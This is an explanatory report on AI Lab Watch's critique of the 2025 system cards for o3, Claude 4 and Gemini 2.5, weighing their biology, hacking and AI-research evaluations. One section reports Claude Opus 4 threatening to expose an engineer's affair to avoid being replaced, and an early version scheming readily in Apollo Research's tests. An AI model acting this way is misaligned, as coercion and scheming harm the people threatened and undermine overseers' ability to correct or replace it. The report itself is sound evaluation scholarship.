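# AI Lab Watch's commentary on the 2025 system cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5

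## What is AI Lab Watch, and what is a system card meant to show?

AI companies usually publish a report with each powerful new model, explaining how they tested it and why they consider it safe to release. On 9 June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not justify their conclusions. An "eval", or evaluation, is a test of the model. The models' test results often looked strong, he wrote, and the companies usually did not explain why such results indicated safety, especially for biological weapons and hacking. He added that the tests understated what the models could do.

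The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the first half of 2025. Other developers gave him little to examine. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but shared no results, and Amazon briefly tested its Nova models but also didn't share what it found.

### One person's scorecard

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024, he described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) as unincorporated, unfunded and his work alone. He listed actions that AI companies could take to reduce extreme risks and scored each company using public information about what it was doing. He also wrote a blog, where the June 2025 post appeared, and kept lists of the companies' commitments and of what he called their integrity incidents.

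He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, with seven weighted categories. These are the scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) showed on 13 July 2025 for the three companies at issue:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
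| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Weighted total** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

"Scheming" here means a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working against their safety measures to gain power. Meta scored 5% overall, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

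Roughly three quarters of each leading company's total came from two rows, risk assessment and safety research. Risk assessment covers dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something gravely harmful or help someone else do it. Anthropic scored 44% on that row, while Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored 1% or less. Anthropic's score is consistent with a post that attacks its testing, because Stein-Perlman could credit a company for running such tests at all and still reject its conclusions.

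The percentages deserve limited trust, as Stein-Perlman himself acknowledged. He endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers, and said the weights and many of the scores were largely judgment calls. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, his announcement of the rebuilt version, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers". One reader asked what a score of 37%, or even 100%, was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as informative and better than any substitute then available.

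At least one other organisation published comparable ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Anthropic also came first on AI Lab Watch's list, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in the opposite order, so the ranking below first place depends a good deal on who picks the criteria. The argument about the safety reports does not rely on any of these grades.

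Stein-Perlman also built a narrower site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, where he went through the companies' capability tests one by one. It was still in beta in June 2025. He explained under the June post that he had noticed the companies running and interpreting these tests poorly, that some experts knew it, and that nobody else had written it up. In August 2025 he added a small scorecard on how the companies were handling misuse, security and misalignment. He stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute has continued its index. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again has a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a C.

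### What a system card contains

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's testing and safety. Google calls it a "model card". These reports have no fixed format and cover far more than catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models runs to more than 120 pages. It covers refusals of harmful requests, bias, attacks on models that operate a computer, the models' tendency to deceive and to cheat on coding tasks, and their possible welfare. The dangerous capability evaluations start on page 88.

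OpenAI (2025) organized its card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini similarly. The card starts with tests of refusals, factual errors and bias, then summarizes work by outside testers such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It also covers OpenAI's own tests for dangerous capabilities.

Refusal tests, which measure a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, are easy to confuse with capability tests, which measure how much help it could give. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 answered 98.43% of plainly forbidden requests harmlessly, but that figure doesn't measure how much the model could help someone who got past the refusals. To measure ability, Anthropic also tested "helpful-only" versions of the models, which lacked the training that makes a model decline.

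A company needs a chain of reasoning to get from a capability test to a statement about safety. OpenAI's approach to biological weapons is one example. OpenAI released o3 under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the threat that terrorists without a state behind them carry out more attacks with known biological or chemical agents. The framework also sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it demands stronger protection. OpenAI then chooses tests and runs them on the model, and someone has to explain why a given score places the model above or below the threshold. Finally, an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards the model needs, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice.

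Stein-Perlman's main complaint is about the interpretation of test results. A threshold describes what people could accomplish with a model's help, but most of the tests produce scores on a set of questions, and no formula converts one into the other. Anthropic conceded in its card that it was not sure how uplift in a test (how much better people do with the model than with ordinary tools) translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. OpenAI set itself a fairly demanding standard by tracking a category of risk only if it can find or build tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A reader may therefore reasonably expect to learn how closely a particular test does so.

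Like Stein-Perlman, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found this step missing, writing in summer 2025 that the reasoning linking a test to the risk was "usually absent" from the companies' reports.

He asked companies to say how they interpreted their results and which results would change their minds, and he thought this should be easy. It may be harder for biology than he suggests. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, though it shared its full assessment with outside testing partners. Readers of the card therefore cannot always tell whether the company lacked an argument or kept it private. But this secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving out the general form of the argument, since a company can explain what sort of evidence would count without publishing anything a weapon-maker could use.

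Stein-Perlman was himself unsure how much good tests would achieve. In a comment under the post, he wrote that he did not expect the results to affect safeguards or release decisions much in practice. The usual argument for testing is that it lets a company learn of a risk in time to respond.

### The three thresholds and what the companies concluded

OpenAI calls its threshold "High". For biology and chemistry, a model reaches it by giving people with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. For hacking, the model must remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. For AI research, it must have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career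 engineer as an assistant.

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI announced that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any of the three areas. Stein-Perlman objected to the threshold as well as the tests. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he wrote that the biology definition leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, and he called the hacking definition vague. If he is right, even a perfect test could not establish whether a model had reached the threshold.

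Anthropic's threshold is named after the protection it triggers, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). For weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measures success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI's baseline is 2021.

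At Anthropic, one internal team tests the model at several stages of training and writes a report, a second team criticises it, and the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide which safety standard applies. The report to them combines the scores achieved by any version of the model, so that a weak final version cannot hide a stronger earlier one. In May 2025 they released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under the lower standard, ASL-2. They applied the stronger protection to Opus 4 as a precaution. They had not established that it had crossed the threshold, but they could not rule this out by showing from the test results that it fell below. They did rule out the next level, ASL-4, which for weapons means substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. They also concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3.

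Google DeepMind's equivalent is a Critical Capability Level, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. The company sets an alert threshold below that level. When a model reaches the threshold, the company looks more closely at how near the model is to the critical level, according to the passage of its framework that Stein-Perlman quoted. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking. Its stated reason on weapons was that the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages".

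### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

In a later post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that a company can show either that its model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the model is safe even if it has them.

An argument from lack of capability is weaker if the model does well on the tests. Poor results support the argument only if the testers seriously tried to get the model's best performance. This effort, which includes choosing the prompts, tools and number of tries, is called elicitation, and Stein-Perlman's second complaint is about its quality.

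If a model scores high on tests of dangerous capabilities, the company can still argue that the model is safe, but it has to show that its safeguards work. Filters must stop the model from giving users dangerous answers, and security must keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone would need to run a copy without the filters. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence in its releases, and that it would soon need safeguards it could rely on.

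The Claude 4 release used both arguments. For the risk of novices building weapons with Opus 4, Anthropic relied on safeguards, so believing that the model is dangerous doesn't refute the company's argument. For Sonnet 4, it relied on tests as evidence that the model lacked the capability. If Anthropic misread those tests, it released Sonnet 4 without the protections its own policy called for. The arguments for Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore the natural targets of the June post. By the end of August, all four companies with leading models at the time (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) had moved to relying on safeguards for biology.

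### Why the criticism leaves out blackmail

The most widely reported finding in the Claude 4 card concerned blackmail rather than weapons. Anthropic placed Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as having the same values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to resort to blackmail or accept its replacement.

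A reader of the June post suggested that the blackmail episode was another case of poor reporting, since the card gave it so little space. Stein-Perlman disagreed. He replied that he had written about capability tests because the companies relied on them to conclude that their models were safe. Alignment tests check what a model is inclined to do, such as whether it deceives people or resists being shut down, and by his account Anthropic did not rely on them for its conclusion. It also wasn't obvious to him what further detail about the blackmail would have helped.

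How Anthropic made its decision fits his reading. It chose the safety level based on the models' abilities in weapons, hacking and autonomous action, and some alarming alignment results did not change that choice. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests for deception, found that an early version of Opus 4 schemed so readily that Apollo advised against releasing that version. Anthropic attributed the scheming largely to excessive obedience to harmful instructions. It said it had since mostly corrected that fault, but it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model.

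Anthropic found "concerning behavior in Claude Opus 4 along many dimensions" but did not consider this a major new risk, partly because the model was poor at pursuing harmful aims on its own.

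## Did the reports show that the models could not help make biological weapons?

The published evidence did not rule out that the models could help make biological weapons, but it also fell far short of showing that they could. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic relied mostly on written questions about laboratory work and dangerous biology. A low score on such questions is reassuring, since a model that cannot answer them is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. High scores are harder to interpret, and Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found them very ambiguous after reviewing eight companies' biology tests for the research group Epoch AI. Written questions leave out much of what makes the real task hard, such as manual skill and access to a laboratory, so a model could outscore experts and still be of little use to an amateur.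 By spring 2025 many of the scores were high, so the companies needed some further argument that their models were safe.

### OpenAI: "on the cusp"

OpenAI concluded that o3 did not reach its High threshold. But it also wrote that several tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. It found that o3 could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered this risk limited because such experts know so much to begin with.

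Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 did well on the first of OpenAI's four biology tests and matched or substantially beat human experts on the rest. The card mostly bears him out:

- **Long-form questions** cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to its release. A version of o3 trained not to refuse scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI noted that the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that it would soon be too easy to be informative.
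- **Virology troubleshooting** consists of 350 multiple-choice questions about experiments that have gone wrong. o3 scored 59%, against a human average of 40%.
- **Tacit knowledge** questions ask for know-how that people usually pick up by working in the field. o3 beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert, who scored 63%, but not the experts' consensus score of 80%.
- **ProtocolQA** consists of 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, which OpenAI rewrote so that the model had to answer in its own words. Nineteen PhD scientists had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. Only one version of o3, with web browsing and without refusals, beat the median, and none reached the consensus.

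ProtocolQA fits his summary least well, because it is the only one of the four on which most versions of o3 did worse than a typical expert. OpenAI could have based an argument on this result but did not.

GPT-4o, a much weaker model, beat the human average on the virology test too, so passing it doesn't by itself show that a model is newly dangerous. The test's format may also have hidden progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, compared all three companies' cards with a checklist for good reporting and noticed that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single right answer. SecureBio, which wrote the test, recommends a harder format in which a model must select every correct statement and no wrong ones. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Expert virologists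 average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

OpenAI's card showed no improvement, while SecureBio measured a gain of nine points and a score about twice that of the experts. SecureBio published its recommendation after o3 came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but not how that choice might affect the result.

Stein-Perlman was right that the results don't rule out dangerous capabilities in o3. He also thought they seemed to suggest that o3 had such capabilities, which is more than written questions can support. OpenAI did not say what score would have put o3 over the threshold, or why it placed the model just below it.

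### Google DeepMind: six scores and a private judgment

A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. The company concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached it. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a technical report on the whole model family, is later than the card Stein-Perlman read, since it covers versions up to 17 June 2025. It gives the same reason he quoted, that the model did not reliably get a user through the hardest steps.

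Google published scores on six multiple-choice tests. One was SecureBio's virology test in the easier format. Three came from LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, and two from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Google ran each test 100 times with the answers shuffled and reported the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the earlier Gemini models on all six, but Google gave no human scores, so readers could not tell whether the model was at the level of a student or a specialist.

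Reed and her or his colleagues did not need new experiments to fill this gap.

They compared Google's results with expert scores that other researchers had already published. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder format of the test. Even so, with the expert scores added, what Google presented as steady progress between Gemini models also looks like performance at or above expert level.

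Google said it uses multiple-choice tests because the knowledge they cover is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that fails them is less likely to be dangerous. By this reasoning, the tests can provide reassurance only when a model does badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well, so Google's conclusion depends on its other method, open-ended questions. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the post announcing his site, Stein-Perlman had called the open-ended questions the apparent crux and complained that Google shared no details.

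In the later, fuller report, specialists judged the model's answers to biological, radiological and nuclear questions, including some a layperson might ask and others mostly suited to a PhD with years of experience. They found some answers "technically precise and potentially actionable". But Google gave no scores and did not explain how often a model would have to succeed before its help counted as consistent. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger, and the later report does not make this clear either.

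### Anthropic: one trial and many thresholds

Anthropic published far more. Ho and Berg counted ten biology tests for Claude Opus 4, against four for o3, and found that Anthropic alone gave thresholds for particular tests. Opus 4 already had ASL-3 protections, so the disputed claim is that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the ASL-3 level. These are the main results that Anthropic reported for that level:

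| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Safe below 50%; of concern above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| SecureBio virology test, harder format | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
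| LAB-Bench, four tasks | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Approaching |

The uplift trial is the most direct evidence in any of the three cards, because it measured what people could do with a model's help. Ho and Berg found that only Anthropic reported such a trial for its current models, though earlier trials had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided the assisted scores by the control score to get the multiples in the table. Every participant's plan had critical failures, so none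 would have worked as written.

Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for this trial and for the knowledge questions "absurd". He does not explain why in his post, though a footnote refers readers to his other site. For the trial, Ho and Berg offer a likely reason, which is that five times a control score of 25% is 125%, so no model could have reached the upper threshold if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic did not state the maximum score. It gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative threshold but did not define the term. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, the assisted group would have needed to score 105%. If it means the gain divided by the assisted group's score, as Ho and Berg guess, it is equivalent to the fivefold threshold.

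The lower threshold of 2.8 times can be reached with a score of 70%, and it matters more for showing that a model is safe. But the multiple depends heavily on a small control group, whose score Anthropic reported as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If that group had averaged 22%, the same Opus 4 score would have been about 2.9 times as high. If it had averaged 15%, Sonnet 4 would also have reached 2.8 times. The Sonnet 4 group also used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one.

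The threshold for the knowledge questions is also odd. Anthropic would have been concerned if a model had matched or beaten experts on more than 80% of the questions. But a model exactly as good as the experts might beat them on only about half, which is roughly what both Claude models did. ASL-3 is about helping people with an undergraduate science degree, and it isn't obvious why a model would have to outperform people with doctorates to do that. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because they depended on human grading.

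Stein-Perlman also objected that Anthropic repeatedly described Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't make it safe. He somewhat understates the card's evidence, which includes findings about Sonnet 4 itself. Sonnet 4's uplift was well below 2.8 times, and Deloitte's specialists, after questioning the models for three days, judged its improvements too small to increase harm.

Other results did not clear Sonnet 4. On both long virology tasks, it scored in a middle range where Anthropic's own rules required more evaluation. Anthropic responded that the model remained below the "rule-in" threshold of 80%. But showing that a model lacks a capability requires a score below the 50% threshold, and Sonnet 4 scored above that. It also beat the expert average on SecureBio's test, which Anthropic set aside as saturated. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was probably wrong to call the test saturated,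 since the best score recorded at the time was about 44%.

Anthropic had also said in its previous system card that LAB-Bench was no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that in the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported that the new models were below the LAB-Bench threshold without mentioning its earlier statement.

The case for Sonnet 4 therefore appears to have relied heavily on the uplift trial. Opus 4 also stayed under the published threshold of 2.8 times, but Anthropic decided that its result was too close to the threshold to clear the model. That caution was sensible, but it means that Anthropic actually applied a lower threshold, somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53 times.

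### What the checklist comparison found

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti provide the best independent check on Stein-Perlman's reading, because they examined the same three companies' cards systematically. They used STREAM, a checklist they had helped to write, which lists what a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological test, such as the number of questions, the grading method and the performance of human experts. For most tests, two of them scored the card separately, and all three then settled any differences. They sent their assessments to the companies, which could object before the scores were final.

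Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the tally were partly met by at least one card, and eight were fully met by at least one. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-reported test in Google's card at least partly met five of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in Anthropic's met 11 of 23. The tests in OpenAI's card ranged from eight of 22 for the long-form questions to 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA.

No card met the other seven criteria. None included an example question or a full account of how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance. None stated what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion, and Stein-Perlman makes almost exactly this complaint. Anthropic came closest by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how it combined the results to reach a conclusion. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance but does not publish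 them.

These counts measure disclosure, so a company could score badly and still be right about its model. They also leave out uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, so they exclude Anthropic's strongest evidence. Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available. Several other developers had published too little to compare.

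### Reasons to withhold, and reasons for high thresholds

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. A sample question might help someone make a weapon, and a published test can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. A company's methods for getting the best performance from its model may be commercially valuable. A company may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than commit to a formula while the science of testing is immature.

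Reed and colleagues took these concerns seriously but thought companies could work around most of them. A developer can remove a pathogen's name from a sample question, publish one question instead of the whole test, or let an outside party inspect the details and vouch for them. It can also say in advance which kinds of results would worry it, and still change its mind later. The need for secrecy doesn't explain why Anthropic left out the maximum score in its uplift trial.

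One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's high thresholds. The commenter argued that a model should have to score extremely well before anyone treats it as dangerous, because real projects require much more long-term memory and learning on the job than present tests do. This argument is reasonable, and Ho and Berg's doubts about written tests give it some support. But a company that relies on it has to estimate how much harder the real task is, and Anthropic was unsure of that. The commenter also could not see why, on this view, Anthropic would treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

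Another reader asked who decides what a good test is. Nobody had that authority in 2025. STREAM is a common standard for reporting tests, but it does not determine which score should cause alarm. Ho and Berg suggested placing more trust in outside testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute or SecureBio, because a company has an incentive to test lightly when a bad result would bring costly restrictions. Outsiders still do much of this work after the fact. In 2026, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence for Anthropic's claim that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon.

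### The companies change their answer

In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High capability in biology, Fortune (2025) reported. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, the new system performed much like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous capability tests. But this time OpenAI said that the system might have High capability in biology, and relied on safeguards to make it safe.

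This doesn't prove that o3 had crossed the threshold in April. OpenAI may have become more cautious or given weight to evidence it did not publish, and a company can take precautions with a model it believes is probably below the threshold. But if such scores were not enough to rule out the possibility in July, they were not enough to rule it out for o3 in April.

Google also changed its position quickly. It had predicted that models developed before its next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach its critical level in biology, but in August it said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have dangerous capabilities in this area.

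In August, after the companies had begun relying on safeguards, Stein-Perlman assessed whether the safeguards worked in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters could stop most misuse, though not a complete argument for safety. Google had disclosed almost nothing about its filters, and he found xAI's claims dubious. He was more critical of the companies' security against theft of their models. He wrote that Anthropic's protection would be adequate if it worked as described, but that its standard did not cover theft by many insiders. OpenAI gave no substantive details. He considered Google's security credible but too weak for the risk, and xAI's claim to be secure against non-state attackers very implausible.

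## Did the reports show that the models were not dangerous at hacking or AI research?

The companies had better evidence on hacking and AI research than on biology. Their tests had the models carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and the models failed many of the harder tasks. All three companies concluded that their models were below the dangerous level. But OpenAI and Google did not say what hacking scores would have led them to conclude otherwise, and Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking. Low scores are also weak evidence that a model is not dangerous if the company tested it badly, which is Stein-Perlman's second complaint.

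### Hacking

Most of the hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string. OpenAI and Anthropic also built simulated networks, where a model has to work its way from one machine to another and steal data. These are the main results, with Anthropic's added up across five types of challenge:

| Model | Easiest challenges | Middle level | Hardest level | Attempts allowed | Simulated networks |
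|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89% | 68% | 59% | 12 | Solved neither of two without ready-made code |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 | 30 | "Generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 | Not stated | None reported |

Each company graded difficulty in its own way, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

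OpenAI said it placed o3 below its High threshold because the model did not "sufficiently succeed" at the professional-level challenges and could not get through either simulated network unless the testers gave it part of the solution as code. Stein-Perlman replied that OpenAI never said what success rate would be sufficient. He pointed out that Deep Research, a web research tool built on an early version of o3, had already reached 70% on the professional challenges without internet access.

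In OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the released version scored 70% with internet access and 47% without. Stein-Perlman may have meant a research version without safety training, whose settings OpenAI had adjusted to improve its offline results. Internet access matters because Deep Research often found published solutions to the challenges online. Its professional-level score with one attempt per challenge fell from 29.6% to 17.7% when OpenAI removed the attempts that had benefited from such hints. OpenAI wrote that the 70% result fell short of High, so it seems to have had a cutoff in mind that o3's 59% would not have reached either, though it rewrote its framework between the two releases. It did not publish the cutoff or explain why a model below it would be safe.

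The simulated networks are better evidence. One imitated a small online shop, where the model had to find an administrator's password on one server, use it to break into another and then steal data from cloud storage. The other was designed to be easier and had only two machines. o3 failed on both, even when the testers gave it a rough plan. OpenAI had argued in the Deep Research card that such tests are more realistic because a real intruder has to search for a weakness, link several steps together and avoid detection, whereas a capture-the-flag player knows that a weakness exists and gets a hint about where to start. Stein-Perlman quoted this second reason but did not rebut it separately. The result still leaves some doubt, because on the easier network the smaller o4-mini reached every milestone that OpenAI tracked without help and failed only at the final step.

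Irregular, an outside security company then called Pattern Labs, supported OpenAI's conclusion after running its own tests. o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy challenges, seven of the 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Irregular found that the models sometimes ignored key information they had just discovered, and judged that they did not pose a significant risk as hacking tools.

Anthropic concluded that its Claude 4 models did not have "catastrophically risky capabilities" in hacking. It named two kinds of test as its key indicators. The first was a set of four network challenges, and Opus 4 solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones. Stein-Perlman correctly noted that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had solved none of four, but the earlier set had two easy and two medium challenges, so Anthropic had changed either the challenges or their grading.

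The second indicator was a set of three simulated networks with 25 to 50 machines each. Anthropic gave no scores for Opus 4, only the comparison with Sonnet 3.7, and did not test Sonnet 4. The earlier card for Sonnet 3.7 reported that it achieved every objective on two of the three networks at least once in five tries, so Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4 must have done very well. In that card, Anthropic also gave a reason to discount such results. The model worked through a special program that handled the low-level steps of the attack and did not yet work outside these scenarios. The Claude 4 card called the same networks Anthropic's most realistic test but left out this explanation, so readers could not tell how a model could do well on a key indicator and still be safe.

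Anthropic had a clearer argument based on another group of challenges, which involved exploiting insecure software on a remote server. It described these as effective for ruling out danger. In the Sonnet 3.7 card, it had said a model would need to solve nearly all the easy and medium ones before it could meaningfully help with real operations. Opus 4 solved five of the seven easy and medium challenges and neither of the two hard ones. Stein-Perlman mentioned this rationale only in a footnote, and Anthropic did not state the "nearly all" standard again.

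Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the company's alert threshold for help with high-impact attacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster countermeasures, but did not publish the threshold. In May, Stein-Perlman wrote that Google had not shown that the model was not dangerous, and that a better set-up might well reveal dangerous capabilities. In June, he thought the scores were low enough to suggest that it was not dangerous, and criticised only the missing thresholds.

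He did not explain the change. The two judgments are compatible, since testers can get a low score by not trying hard enough, and the card contains little about how Google ran the tests. Google later disclosed that it had let the model run commands and write scripts, and allowed between 10 and 50 attempts per challenge. It also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in versions up to early June, had solved six of the 12 hardest challenges instead of four. Google still placed the model below the critical level, but his caution in May looks more justified than his milder view in June.

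### AI research

The companies test for skill at AI research because a model that could do much of this work might speed up AI development so much that they could not manage the risks. OpenAI argued that o3 was good at well-specified coding but poor at more open-ended work. A version of o3 resolved 71% of the real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. o3 scored 18% on PaperBench, which requires a model to reproduce recent AI papers from scratch. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, while OpenAI estimated that real research projects take from a month to more than a year. These results support OpenAI's conclusion. But o3 also reproduced 44% of a sample of code changes made by OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI did not say what score would cause concern.

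Anthropic came closest to what Stein-Perlman wanted. Its threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It committed in advance to considering that ability ruled out if a model scored below 0.6 on a set of research tasks. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365. Four staff members each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own work, and none thought it could replace a junior researcher.

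Anthropic's evidence was more mixed for a lower checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult software problems, fewer than the required half. On a task about removing near-duplicate lines from a file, it succeeded in 32.6% of trials, above the limit of 20%. Sonnet 4 also exceeded the limit. Anthropic then said the task was no longer valid for ruling out the ability.

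Google relied on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. A score of 0 matches the basic solution the model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73. Google later explained that it set its alert threshold above human performance because the tasks are short, need little background knowledge and should be especially easy for AI. Stein-Perlman had asked for this sort of explanation, but Google still did not say what the threshold was.

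### Why a weak set-up undermines a low score

A high score shows that a model can do a task, but a low score may only mean that the testers set the model up badly. Stein-Perlman gives the examples of a model that lacks a crucial tool, gives up too early or puts its answer in the wrong format. Users can fix such problems, so a company that leaves them in place will underestimate what people could do with the model.

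The companies describe similar failures themselves. Anthropic noticed that Sonnet 3.7 tended to stop its simulated attacks after stealing only part of the data. OpenAI suspected that the older o3-mini did badly on the test using staff code changes partly because it had trouble calling its tools. OpenAI also warned that its results were a "lower bound" and that better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal more ability.

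A company can allow for this by setting its alarm threshold well below the dangerous level, as Google does. The margin has to be larger than the improvement a skilled user could achieve, and outsiders cannot judge whether it is without knowing how the company ran its tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found that none of the three cards fully described how the biology tests were run.

The Claude 4 card contains a good example that Stein-Perlman did not use. On the research tasks with the 0.6 limit, both new models scored below the older Sonnet 3.7, which had reached 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating why, but suggested that it might be partly because the prompts and configuration had been tuned mainly for Sonnet 3.7. The scores therefore probably understate the new models' abilities. But Opus 4's score would have had to be about 70% higher to reach the limit, so Anthropic's conclusion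 could still be right even if the score was fairly far below what the model could do.

### One attempt or several

The number of attempts also affects the score. Researchers write pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is:

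1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time would score 10% if given one attempt and 65% if given ten. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts, and Stein-Perlman quotes its reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved" to succeed much more often.

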